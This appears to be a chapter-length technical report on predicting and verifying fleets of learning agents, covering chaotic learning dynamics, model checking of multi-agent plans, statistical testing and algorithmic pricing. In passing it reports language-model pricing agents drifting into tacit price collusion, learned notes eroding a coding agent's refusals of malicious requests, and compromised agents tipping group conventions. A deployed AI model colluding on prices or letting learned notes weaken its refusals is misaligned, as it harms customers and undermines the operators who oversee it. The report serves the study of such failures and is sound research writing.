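*Q*′ = (1 − *α*)*Q* + payoff

The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(*βQ*). Here *α* is the rate at which the player forgets, and *β* is how strongly the scores affect the choice. With *α* = 0 this is essentially the drivers' rule.

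Learning usually settled when the players forgot quickly and one player's gain was the other's loss. It was usually chaotic when they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated. In the most complicated cases, a move could be very likely for a while and then have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for a long period. Some games also looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled. Erratic behaviour therefore may not continue, and a group that has been calm for a week may not have converged.

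More players make things worse. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the calculation to *p* players. When payoffs are unrelated, learning settles to a single outcome only if

*α*/*β* > √(e(*p* − 1))

where e is about 2.718. If *β* is 0.05, two players must forget at least 8% of their old scores each round, and six players must forget at least 18%. The requirement has no upper limit as the group grows. When the players compete, the alternative to settling is usually chaos. When their interests are aligned, it is a choice among several stable outcomes, so behaviour does settle but the starting point decides where.

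These formulas assume random payoffs, very many possible moves and slow learning. The simulations covered only two to five players, and they matched the theory less well with five, where computing limits allowed only four moves each. The formulas therefore indicate what makes a group hard to predict, but they can't be relied on to calculate how predictable a particular fleet will be. The remedy depends on the cause. Faster forgetting helps in these random games, but it wouldn't help the 3,333 drivers, whose problem is the size of each step.

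### Limits on any general method

*Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) shows that learning in games with a finite table of payoffs can effectively simulate any behaviour. This is a strong reason to doubt that any analysis could predict every group's behaviour from its learning rule alone. Knowing that the agents use a well-regarded learning rule rules out very little, so a useful prediction has to draw on the details of the particular game.

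Changing the learning rule doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis and colleagues (2022) looked for learning rules under which players can end up only at Nash equilibria in the long run, and can't get stuck in other cycles. They prove that at least one game allows no such rule. The proof covers rules that change behaviour continuously, and the paper says a similar argument works for learning in rounds. The paper doesn't say how often such games occur in practice.

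Computing time may be a more common obstacle. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that if every game had an easily computed rule that reached equilibrium, P would equal PPAD. That would mean there are fast methods for a class of search problems, including finding Nash equilibria, that computer scientists generally believe to be hard. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and according to the paper, a proof will probably need new mathematics.

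All these results concern equilibrium, but a group can reach equilibrium and still behave badly. Pricing programs, for example, can settle on high prices and stay there. An operator whose bound is a maximum daily load doesn't need equilibrium, as long as the load stays below the maximum as it swings.

### What remains predictable

**Low regret.** A learner's regret is its total loss over time minus the loss it would have had by always choosing the best single option. Many learning rules guarantee that average regret falls towards zero, whatever the other players do. In simple route games with very many drivers, this implies that traffic is near equilibrium on almost all days. In other games, it gives only a bound on averages. Andrade and colleagues found that regret fell quickly to zero along one of their complicated paths, so low regret doesn't make the path predictable.

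The guarantee can also take a long time to become useful. It requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, whereas the drivers' rate is fixed. Chotibut and colleagues give the standard bound on average regret after *T* days as

(*M* + 1)·√(ln *k* / *T*)

where *M* is the largest possible cost and *k* is the number of options. With 3,333 drivers, the worst journey takes 200 minutes and there are two routes. It would take about 1,120 days to guarantee an average regret below 5 minutes and about 77 years to guarantee less than one minute. Actual regret could fall faster, but the operator couldn't count on it. If traffic also keeps growing, even quite slowly, a shrinking learning rate may never stabilise the group.

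The team also cites simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan in which 20 mobile devices chose among three networks. Devices using multiplicative weights or a well-known variant failed to settle and did worse than devices making simple greedy choices, so the problem can occur with only 20 agents.

**Potential games** are easier to predict. In such a game, a single function of everyone's choices falls whenever one player switches to an option that is better for that player. If players switch one at a time, the function keeps falling until no player can do better by switching. The route game is a potential game, and it is unstable because everyone moves at once. An operator can therefore make a fleet more predictable by letting its agents update in turn, but this creates more mixtures of old and new versions to test.

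A small change to the learning rule can have the same effect. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, compared two versions of multiplicative weights that textbooks treat as nearly interchangeable. The first multiplies a route's weight by (1 − *ε*)^*C*, where *C* is the route's cost and *ε* is the learning rate. With two players and two identical routes, it can alternate forever between two states. The second multiplies the weight by 1 − *εC* and always converges in congestion games, with any number of players, even if they all move at once.

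The second version works only if *εC* is always below 1. With 1,000 drivers, the worst journey takes 60 minutes, so each driver's learning rate *ε* must be below 1/60 per minute. With 3,333 drivers, it must be below 1/200. Drivers using this version must therefore learn more slowly as traffic grows.

**Slow learning** can also make a group stable under the original rule. The group of 3,333 drivers would be stable if each cut a route's weight by less than 2.5% per minute instead of 5.8%, but they would take longer to adapt when a road closed. Slow learning does not solve the problem when the players' interests conflict, as rock-paper-scissors shows.

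### Groups of language models

Agents built on language models don't follow any of these formulas exactly, so researchers have to measure how they respond to one another. In experiments so far, these agents have mostly tended to join the crowd, whereas drivers avoid it.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents (48 for one model) play a game in which agents succeed by choosing the same name from a list. The groups reached shared conventions, and interaction systematically amplified the agents' individual biases. When the only names were the letters Q and M, the agents' memories already leaned clearly towards M by the third interaction. Surveying the agents before they interacted would have underestimated how strongly the group would favour M.

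The same researchers tested how small a committed minority could be and still overturn a convention. They started groups in complete agreement on one letter, then introduced agents that always used the other. They counted the convention as overturned when, after the minority arrived, 95% of recent interactions succeeded, measured over the last 72 interactions in a group of 24. They ran the test with the stronger letter as the convention and again with the weaker one. An operator would also need to test each convention separately, since a threshold measured for one may not hold for another. A few compromised agents could have a large effect on a fleet whose agents copy the majority.

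*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) varied group size across the full range in a similar coordination game. Interaction among the agents amplified the underlying model's biases in some cases, and overrode them or created new ones in others. Group size affected the results non-linearly and differently for each model, so extrapolating from a pilot with a few agents is risky. But above a critical size, a deterministic calculation predicted which convention a group would reach from a given starting point.

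This can be reconciled with the finding that more players make learning harder to predict. A large group averages out its members' chance choices, which makes prediction easier when the average path leads to one of a few conventions. It wouldn't help predict what the drivers will do, because their average path is itself unstable.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) offers a way to make such predictions. The researchers measured how likely an agent was to choose opinion A for different levels of support in the group. The responses fitted an S-shaped curve with two parameters, the pull of the majority, *β* (unrelated to the earlier *β*), and the model's own bias, *h*. Physicists use the same kind of curve for magnets. In its usual form, if *m* is the share supporting A minus the share supporting B, the next value is

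*m*′ = tanh(*βm* + *h*)

Suppose *β* = 1.5 and *h* = 0.1 (both invented). With no majority to follow, an agent chooses A about 55% of the time. But a group that starts with 90% support for B stays there, because *m* = −0.8 gives tanh(−1.1), which is about −0.8. The tipping point is about 40% support for A. A group that starts above it moves to about 95% support for A, and one that starts below it moves to about 90% support for B. Testing the agents one at a time would show a mild preference for A but would not reveal that the group could stay at 90% support for B.

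The study repeated its measurements for three models, in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the pull of the majority stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the bias tended to shrink. A stronger pull and a weaker bias both make it easier for a group to stay with an opinion that its members wouldn't choose alone. In the example, B stops being stable once *h* exceeds about 0.21, so a weaker bias towards A gives less protection against the group staying with B.

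The collusion game of Han and colleagues has a tipping point too, but its agents also learned from the results of each round. Such learning can change the response curve. An operator who relies on such a curve should measure it again whenever the model changes, the agents' memory gets longer or they receive a new batch of shared lessons. Even an up-to-date curve shows only where the group tends to go from a given starting point. A persistent customer or an attacker can push the group across a tipping point it would rarely reach by itself.

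## Proving that the bounds hold, and proving it again after learning

A bound has to hold even on the paths that a group rarely takes. Formal verification covers every path, but the proof applies to a mathematical model of the group, which may be wrong.

### How a model checker works

Model checking is a leading automatic method for proving that a bound holds. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with transitions between them, and writes the bound as a formula. A program then visits every state the system can reach from its starting states. If none breaks the bound, the completed search is a proof. Otherwise, the program prints a counterexample, which is a path to a state that breaks the bound.

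Suppose two refund agents share a budget with room for one more refund. Each agent is idle, approved or paid. An idle agent gets approval as long as no payment has registered, and an approved agent can pay at any time. The bound is that they never both pay. The search starts with both agents idle, reaches all nine combinations and finds this path:

(idle, idle) → (approved, idle) → (approved, approved) → (paid, approved) → (paid, paid)

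This is the same problem that forced the shop to lower its payment threshold to £1,520. Now suppose each agent can get approval only while the other is idle. The search reaches five states: both agents idle, or one approved or paid while the other is idle. None breaks the bound, so the new rule works in this model whatever order the agents act in.

No single state can break a bound that requires an event to happen eventually. But a system with finitely many states must revisit one if it runs forever, so the checker looks for a reachable loop in which the event never happens.

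### Why groups are harder

Ten agents with 20 states each have 20¹⁰ joint states, or about 10¹³. Visiting them all at a million states a second would take nearly four months. Giving each agent one more bit of memory, enough to record whether its last customer left a good rating, doubles its number of states. This multiplies the number of joint states by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the search would then take about 330 years.

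Checkers can often avoid visiting states one at a time. Symbolic checkers use formulas to describe large sets of states, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, say they can handle around 10¹⁵ states and beyond. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, mentions a system with 10¹²⁰ states that researchers had checked. But many of these shortcuts work only for certain kinds of system, and Gordon found none designed for rechecking a system after it had learned.

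### Two rovers and a lander

Diana Gordon, of the US Navy's AI research centre, wanted agents that could learn, recheck their bounds and still respond in time. She replaces Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm people, with properties that a program can test, such as "Never delete a user's file".

The running example is a planetary mission with three agents. A far rover, F, collects samples and delivers them to an intermediary rover, I, which takes them to a lander, L. The lander can receive samples and data, transmit to Earth or pause. Each agent's plan is a finite-state automaton, which lists the agent's states, the actions it may take in each state and the conditions for moving to another. At every step, each agent chooses an action, observes the relevant actions of the others and moves to its next state.

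F and I have two states each and L has three, so the combined plan, called the product, has 12 joint states. In one of these, F is in its collecting state, I is in its receiving state and L is in its transmitting state. If F then delivers while I receives and L transmits, both rovers move to their delivering states and the lander moves to its receiving state, ready for I's delivery.

Gordon checks two coordination properties:

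- I never delivers while L is transmitting: □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit)
- Whenever F delivers, L eventually receives: □(F-deliver → ◇L-receive)

Here □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Gordon calls the first kind an invariance property, which is an example of safety, and the second a response property, which is an example of liveness. The model checker confirmed both. Gordon doubts that most readers could do so by inspecting the three small plans.

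Once the mission is under way, the agents take turns to learn. An agent changes its own plan and sends it to the agent with the most computing power, here the lander. The lander forms the product again and checks it. If the check fails, the agent that made the change can try a different one or repair its plan.

### Changes that never need a new check

Some kinds of learning can't break a property that already holds. Let *L*(*S*) be the set of all endless sequences of actions that plan *S* allows. The plan satisfies a property if every sequence in *L*(*S*) does. When learning only removes options, the new plan *S*′ allows no new sequences:

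*L*(*S*′) ⊆ *L*(*S*)

Every remaining sequence satisfied the property before, so it still does. If the lander's transmitter breaks, for instance, the lander can delete "transmit" from its permitted actions without another check.

This result also holds for response properties, though less obviously. If a deletion removes a step between F's delivery and L's receipt, it removes the whole sequence from *L*(*S*), so the proof doesn't have to cover sequences that stop halfway. A plan that allowed no endless sequences would satisfy every property, so Gordon requires the learner to check separately that its new plan isn't useless.

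The results for other changes depend on whether the agents share one joint plan or each learn on their own.

| Change to a plan | Shared plan, invariance | Shared plan, response | Separate plans, either property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition, narrow its condition or remove a permitted action | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state, or make the agent stay where it is | Safe | Needs a check | Needs a check |
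| Add a transition, broaden a condition or move a condition to a new transition | Needs a check | Needs a check | Needs a check |

Staying in the same state is safe for invariance properties in a shared plan because it makes no new action reachable, but it can break a response property by creating a loop in which the response never occurs.

When agents have separate plans, even an invariance property can fail after learning. Suppose the lander, L, learns to stay in its transmitting state in the situation where it used to switch to receiving. When rover F delivers, rover I receives and L transmits, the group now reaches a joint state in which both rovers are ready to deliver and L is still ready to transmit. At the next step, rover I can only deliver, and L may transmit at the same time, which breaks the first coordination property. This can happen even though neither rover has changed and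 the lander's own plan, which contains no new actions, looks harmless.

### Checking only what changed

When a change does need a check, the lander can reuse most of its earlier work. For example, three agents with 45 states each have a product of 45³ = 91,125 states. With 12 possible joint actions, the product's transition table has 1,093,500 entries. If one agent changes where a single joint action leads from one of its states, at most 45² = 2,025 of those entries change. Gordon's incremental algorithm updates only these. It then restarts the search from the affected states that the group could already reach, following the changed transition first, so it doesn't need to repeat the part of the search that came before the change.

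An even faster check exists for agents that share one plan and broaden the condition on an existing transition. For an invariance property, the checker only has to confirm that the newly allowed actions aren't forbidden. For a response property, it rejects any addition that could start a new obligation or replace a required response. This test never approves a harmful change, but it can reject harmless ones.

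Gordon timed these methods on randomly generated plans for three agents, built to satisfy the chosen property at the start. The tests covered five properties of each kind, with six runs per property. The table gives average times, including the time to form the product again, for plans with 45 states per agent.

| Kind of learning and property | Full check | Incremental check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
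| Shared plan, broadened condition, response | 2,871 seconds | 0.000006 seconds | About 480 million |
| Shared plan, broadened condition, invariance | 0.205 seconds | 0.000002 seconds | About 100,000 |
| Separate plans, one changed transition, invariance | 0.405 seconds | 0.0018 seconds | About 230 |
| Separate plans, one changed transition, response | 0.771 seconds | 0.093 seconds | About 8 |

The claimed speed-up of half a billion times comes from the first row, where half of the fast method's predictions were false alarms. The comparison also overstates the fast method's advantage, because the full check found an average of 12,553 violations per run and had to search further for each one, while the fast method only had to accept or reject the change. In the experiments with separate plans, which happened to produce no violations, a full check took less than a second.

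The last two rows are closer to a fleet of refund agents that keep their own notes. The savings in those rows are useful, but they don't solve the problem of growth. Ten agents with 45 states each have about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ joint states, and one change to one agent's plan could still affect 45⁹, or about 7.6 × 10¹⁴, entries in the product table.

Gordon's method also assumes that every agent has a small, finite plan and learns through operators that the designer knows. The agents learn one change at a time, and Gordon leaves open whether incremental checking would still be worthwhile for a batch of changes, such as the shop's 20 new lessons a week. The method doesn't handle random behaviour or time limits, so it couldn't check the shop's rule that every complaint gets an answer or a transfer within 24 hours. The model also has to be correct. If a rover's message arrived late, the agents could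 enter a joint state that the check didn't cover.

### Groups of any size

The shop's approval ends when a seventh agent joins because nobody has checked a group of seven. A proof that covered any number of agents would be better. Kouvaros and Lomuscio look for a cutoff, a group size at which a successful check proves that the property holds for groups of any size.

Their agents are copies of one template. This makes it easier to check a property that involves several agents, such as "whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the goal region". With 100 robots there are 9,900 ordered pairs, but because the robots are interchangeable, checking one pair is enough.

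Interchangeable agents also have fewer distinct joint states. As *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) explains, we only need to know how many agents are in each state. For ten agents with 20 states each, this reduces the number of joint states from about 10¹³ to about 20 million.

In general, however, checking whether a group has a given property is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer for every group and every property. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) proves this for groups that agents can join and leave. A group of unlimited size can store a number as the count of agents in a particular state. The count can go up when another agent enters that state and down when one leaves the group. With several such counts, the group can imitate a simple computing machine, and no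 algorithm can correctly answer certain questions about every machine of this kind. A checker that worked for every group would have to answer those questions.

The work on cutoffs avoids this by restricting the problem:

- The agents are copies of a template with finitely many states. The 2019 method could also allow a fixed number of different templates.
- The property can't refer to the next step, because such a property could be used to count the agents, which makes the problem undecidable.
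- The property must apply to all agents and all possible runs.
- In a group that agents can join and leave, only finitely many may take part in any one run, although there is no limit on that number.

Even these restrictions don't always make the problem decidable. Kouvaros and colleagues found a complete procedure for one class of changing groups but only a partial procedure for another. For groups that keep the same members during a run, *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) gives cutoff procedures for three patterns of interaction. Kouvaros's thesis, which has the same title, introduces MCMAS-P, a tool that selects a procedure suited to the system. Some of the procedures are incomplete, so they may not give an answer even when one exists.

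In an example from the 2019 paper, any number of trains share a tunnel, and no two may be inside together. A train can start to enter only if the signal is green and the other trains are all waiting. Once it enters, the signal turns red until the train leaves. This keeps trains apart however many there are. Taken literally, though, the rule never lets a lone train in, because it requires at least one other train to be waiting. Checking that a train can eventually enter would reveal this mistake, which a check for collisions would miss.

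A cutoff is consistent with the example of the drivers, whose behaviour became unstable at about 1,390 drivers, because the method in the 2019 paper wouldn't apply to them. In that paper's model, an agent responds to which actions the others take, but not to how many of them take each action. The paper says the model could allow counting up to a fixed number, but journey times depend on the exact number of drivers on each route.

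The shop's payment limit also depends on the number of agents. A seventh agent would raise the possible excess over the £1,520 threshold from £480 to £560, so the day's total could reach almost £2,080. A successful check with six agents therefore doesn't cover seven. If the payment service reserved the money before approving each refund, the limit would hold for any number of agents.

Other methods relax some of the restrictions. An amount of money has no largest value, so an agent that keeps a running total may have infinitely many states. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2017), in *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction*, replace such values with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the total below £1,520?" *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) presents a method that works directly with logical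 formulas and needs no cutoff. Avoiding cutoffs is useful because researchers have to adapt cutoff methods to each class of system, and *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems (technical report)* (2021) reports that no cutoffs are known for the puzzles it studies.

All these proofs assume that the template stays fixed, so anything an agent learns has to be part of its state. Two agents can then learn different things and still count as copies of the same template. But each bit of memory doubles the number of states an agent can have.

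### Agents with neural networks

A neural network has no readable list of states and transitions to check, so one solution is to train the agent first, then verify a simpler model of its behavior. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, considers this approach brittle when the agent's goals or surroundings keep changing. Other methods build verification into training, for example with shields or networks that learn a mathematical certificate of safety. According to Delgrange, these methods need an accurate model of the dangers or full knowledge of how the surroundings behave, or they don't scale to large problems.

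Researchers can also train a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and measure how far its predictions may be from reality. A proof about the world model has to allow for this error. If each step's prediction is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the calculated risk of a collision within *T* steps could be wrong by as much as *Tε*. With *ε* = 0.001 and 100 steps, if the calculated risk is 1%, the true risk could be as high as 11%.

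Delgrange proposes combining learning and verification in one loop. A person or a language model writes a formal specification, and software turns it into a reward. As the agent learns to earn the reward, it learns a world model. A verifier checks the world model against the specification, uses the result to guide or correct the agent, and reports how closely the model matches the real surroundings.

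The paper's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse without hitting anyone. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut, which its world model predicts will be safe. But the model has little data about the shortcut and doesn't account for the forklifts that use it. The verifier should therefore treat the route as uncertified and reject it until there is more evidence.

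One possible basis for this decision is safe policy improvement. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The method keeps every world model that is plausible given the data, and accepts a new policy *π* only if it does at least as well as the current policy *π*₀ in all of them:

*V*(*π*, *M*) ≥ *V*(*π*₀, *M*) for every plausible model *M*

where *V* is the expected reward. Suppose long experience shows that the main corridor leads to a successful delivery 95% of the time, and the robot has succeeded on all 20 of its trips through the shortcut. A route with a success rate of only 86% would produce 20 successes in a row about once in 20 attempts. If the verifier treats such a route as plausible, it has to reject the shortcut. By the same standard, the robot would need 59 successes in a row before the verifier could accept it.

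A comparison with the current policy doesn't show that either policy stays within a fixed bound. The risk of a wrong decision also grows with repeated updates. If each update had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly accepted, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 updates would be 64%. In a group, the other robots may also start using the shortcut, and the 59 successful trips would then no longer reflect conditions in the warehouse.

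Delgrange's paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and doesn't test the complete loop. Some of its parts already exist.

| Part of the loop | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a specification into a reward | Methods for translating logical formulas into rewards, including some logics that agents can learn efficiently | Using these compact rewards together with a verifiable world model |
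| Verifying while the agent learns | Shields, certificates and safe policy improvement for small problems, with recent theory for neural networks | A practical method for large, changing problems that uses the world model to choose actions |
| Measuring the world model's error | Cautious estimates, which often assume that the data keep the same distribution | Estimates that stay valid as the agent changes its behaviour |
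| Adapting to a new situation | Model checkers that can analyse programs written in a formal language | A reliable loop in which a language model writes and revises those programs with the verifier's help |

Delgrange acknowledges that the last part could produce inconsistent programs and that repeated verification could slow it down. Mistakes in the specification could also grow as the language model revises it. A verifier can show that a program satisfies a formula, but someone still has to decide whether the formula captures what the owner wants.

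### What nobody can yet prove about language-model agents

An agent built on a language model doesn't fit Gordon's method, partly because its memory has too many possible states. A 100-character note written in a 30-character alphabet can take about 10¹⁴⁸ forms. A symbolic checker could still handle them if most notes had the same effect, but the engineer would need to know which ones did.

There is also no reliable way to tell from a note whether it removes or adds options. "Be more careful with refunds" sounds like a restriction, yet it might lead the agent to offer gift vouchers instead. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, strategies learned from ordinary software repair made a coding agent much less likely to refuse malicious requests. An engineer who had rechecked only the agent's repair work would have missed this change. Without a theory of how far a note's effects can spread,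 there is no equivalent of Gordon's incremental check.

The designer can still prove some bounds with a safety envelope, because it leaves the language model out of the proof. The model checker only has to check the software around the agent. In Gordon's terms, learning can then only select from the sequences that the proof already covers:

*L*(learned agent) ⊆ *L*(any permitted action)

If the shop proves in this way that its payment service never pays out £2,000 in a day, it doesn't need another proof after removing a permission, or after new notes or even new weights. It does need one after adding a permission or making any change to the payment service.

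The same approach can't show that an agent will answer a complaint, because an agent that may take any permitted action can keep putting the complaint off. The shop needs a separate timer that passes unanswered complaints to a person before the 24 hours are up. The shop can then verify the timer if the checker can handle time limits.

Many of the bounds that matter to customers therefore have no proof. The shop can't prove that its agents will give refunds to the right people, tell the truth about its policies or avoid copying one another's mistakes. It can only test for these failures and estimate how often they occur.

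## Testing the whole group over time

To estimate how often its refund agents fail, the shop has to test all six agents together, with their real tools, permissions and shared file of lessons, and with learning switched on. Each run also has to last long enough for learning to take effect, since the refund agent in the simulation by Shao and colleagues went wrong only at round 60.

The shop also has to repeat the test many times because, as Mirto and colleagues point out, an agent can take different paths from the same starting state. Classical software testing assumes that the same test gives the same result, but with an agent, one clean run is only weak evidence that the next will be clean.

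### How many runs are enough

Suppose that every run has the same chance *p* of breaking a bound. The chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, the shop needs about 30,000 clean runs to show that a fleet breaks a bound in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. If it can simulate 5,000 runs a night, the test takes six nights. But if the fleet updates every night, those runs will be spread over six versions, with only 5,000 for each. That many clean runs can only show that a version breaks the bound in fewer than 6 in 10,000 runs.

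The shop's plan allows one release a week, so a six-night test just fits if no run fails. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, and the shop would need about 47,000 runs, or ten nights. Even a fleet with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 runs.

This arithmetic works only if the runs are independent. A hundred rounds in one run don't count as a hundred tests, because the agents carry their notes from each round to the next. Similarly, 5,000 runs with six agents don't count as 30,000 tests, because one bad lesson in the shared file can affect all six.

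Testing can also cost more than the harm it prevents. If each run simulates a week of 4,200 complaints, 30,000 runs contain 126 million complaints. At a penny each (an invented price), the test would cost £1.26 million, while the fleet pays out about £8,400 a week in refunds. Testing to a limit of 1 in 100 takes 300 runs and would cost £12,600. The payment service already caps how much the fleet can lose, so the shop should spend its testing budget on harms that no cap covers, such as false statements about customers' rights.

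### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

If six successive versions each complete 5,000 runs without a failure, the combined 30,000 runs support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the average failure rate of the six versions, but not on the rate of each one. The first five could be faultless while the sixth fails 6 times in 10,000 runs. When a fleet is drifting in a bad direction, the newest version is the worst, so the average understates its failure rate.

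Old results are more useful when the shop can show where the new version behaves exactly as the old one did. Suppose a release adds one lesson about faulty shoes, and the logs show that an agent reads it in only 2% of runs. In all the other runs, the fleet does what it would have done before, given the same customers and the same random choices. The new failure rate is then at most

old rate + 0.02 × (failure rate in runs that use the lesson)

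Suppose 60,000 clean runs have already put the old rate below 1 in 20,000. For the total to stay below 1 in 10,000, the failure rate in runs that use the lesson has to be below 1 in 400. The shop can show that with 1,200 clean runs, which take about a quarter of a night. The limit on the total combines two limits that each hold with 95% confidence, so it holds with at least 90% confidence.

The saving disappears if the agents read the lesson in most runs. Each release also uses up part of the allowance, so the shop has to run the full test again after a few releases.

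Past failures are easier to reuse than past successes. If a sequence of customers has caused the fleet to break a bound, every later version should be tested on that sequence before release. The proof about the payment service also applies to later versions.

### Searching for failures

Random runs estimate how often a fleet fails under ordinary conditions, but they are a poor way to find a rare chain of events. If a failure requires ten customers of six types to arrive in one particular order, that order is one of 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, and 30,000 random runs would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including it.

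An evolutionary search can do better. It starts with random sequences of customers, runs the fleet on each one and scores the result, for instance by how far the refund rate rises. It then keeps the highest-scoring sequences, combines them or changes one customer at a time, and repeats. This works if part of the harmful sequence raises the score a little, because the search can then build the rest step by step.

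Hudson and Denzinger (2014), in *Risk management for self-adapting self-organizing emergent multi-agent systems performing dynamic task fulfillment*, applied this method to two simulated delivery vehicles that choose their own jobs on an 11-by-11 grid. An advisor program checks the vehicles' past days for recurring deliveries and gives the vehicles rules, such as to ignore one job or to wait at the expected location of another. On a day with six recurring deliveries, four of these rules cut the total distance from 76.2 to 60.9.

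The search then found two extra deliveries that made the vehicles travel further with the rules than without them, a distance of 129.0 compared with 91.6. One vehicle recognised the start of the usual pattern and drove to the next expected job, which the other vehicle had already taken. Removing one rule reduced the distance to 89.6.

The researchers had also built a more cautious advisor, which simulates the effect of each rule on randomly drawn days before recommending it. In 1,200 random test sequences, this advisor never increased the average distance that the vehicles travelled. By the rule of three, it should increase that distance in fewer than 1 in 400 sequences of this kind. The evolutionary search still found ways to exploit it. In five cases with six recurring and two added deliveries, the advisor's rules raised the average distance from 31% to 91% above the shortest possible.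 Both results can hold because the rule of three applies only to conditions like those in the random tests, and an attacker doesn't choose events at random.

Hudson and Denzinger then put the search inside the advisor, so that the advisor rejects any rule the search can exploit too badly. In the example above, this kept most of the benefit on the ordinary day, and the two extra deliveries no longer did any harm. It worked less well when the attacker could choose all six deliveries. The excess distance was 47% without rules, 138% with the cautious advisor's rules and 100% after the search removed some of them. The researchers also set the rejection threshold for this case after seeing how bad the example was, so it demonstrates the method rather than testing it fairly.

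Scenario coevolution takes this idea further by developing the system and its tests as opponents. As the fleet improves, the test generator searches for harder situations, and the fleet learns from the ones it fails. Passing a scenario proves little once the fleet has learned from it, so the tester has to keep some scenarios out of the fleet's training. Old scenarios are also worth keeping, because two opponents that keep adapting can cycle through the same strategies, and a fleet may forget how to handle a problem that the generator no longer presents.

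A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate, because the sequences it tests are not a random sample. The shop therefore needs random runs to estimate how often the fleet fails and a search to find out how badly it can fail.

### Pricing programs that pass alone and fail together

Economists' studies of pricing programs show how a group can fail even when each member looks sound. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two sellers whose programs each choose among 15 prices. Both programs use Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation and updates the estimate after every round. The programs remember only the prices from the previous round. They try many random prices at first and fewer later. They can't communicate, and their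 code contains no instruction to collude.

The researchers measured the result with the profit gain

Δ = (*π* − *π*_N) / (*π*_M − *π*_N)

where *π* is the average profit that the sellers reach, *π*_N is their profit under competition, and *π*_M is what they would each make if they set prices together like a monopolist. Full competition gives Δ = 0 and perfect collusion gives Δ = 1. In the standard market, where each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Δ was typically between 70% and 90%. At 85%, each seller earns about 44% more than it would under competition.

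To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices climbed back to roughly their old level. The programs had learned to punish undercutting. Δ fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, so larger groups behaved somewhat better in this case.

Testing one program alone would not reveal any of this. Suppose a tester fixes the rival's price at the monopoly level. The seller's most profitable reply is to undercut it by charging about 1.66, which raises the seller's profit from 0.337 to 0.412 a round. A good learner would find that price and appear competitive. But when the rival also learns, it responds to price cuts, and the program learns to keep its price high. A useful test has to run the programs together, measure Δ, and lower one program's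 price to see how the others react.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Assad, Clark and colleagues, studies a real market using the detailed price data that German petrol stations have to report. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its price and how fast it reacted to rivals. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted it, which an individual station doesn't control.

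Margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at those without. In markets with two stations, they rose only when both had adopted the pricing software. In the 2020 working-paper version, the estimated increase was about 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for pairs in which both had adopted. If the software had simply been better at setting prices, stations without competitors should have gained from it too. A pilot at only one station in a two-station market would have missed the effect.

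Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) repeated the pricing experiment with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They first checked that a single agent could find the best price for a monopolist, then let two agents compete for 300 rounds. Before setting each price, an agent read the recent market history and its own earlier notes. They compared two sets of instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion. One included a warning not to undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level under both, and were higher with the profitability warning. A small change in wording can alter the group's behaviour, so the shop should test any such change as a new version.

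### How realistic the pricing results are

The strongest objection to the Q-learning simulations is that the programs learn slowly, typically needing hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At 850,000 rounds, a seller that changed its price once a day would need about 2,300 years, and one that changed it every minute would need 19 months. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then meet rivals it hadn't trained with.

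This objection is weaker for language models, which needed only 300 rounds and no additional training. In Germany, margins began to rise about a year after the stations in a market had adopted the software. That is consistent with the software learning at a practical speed, although the researchers couldn't inspect the programs.

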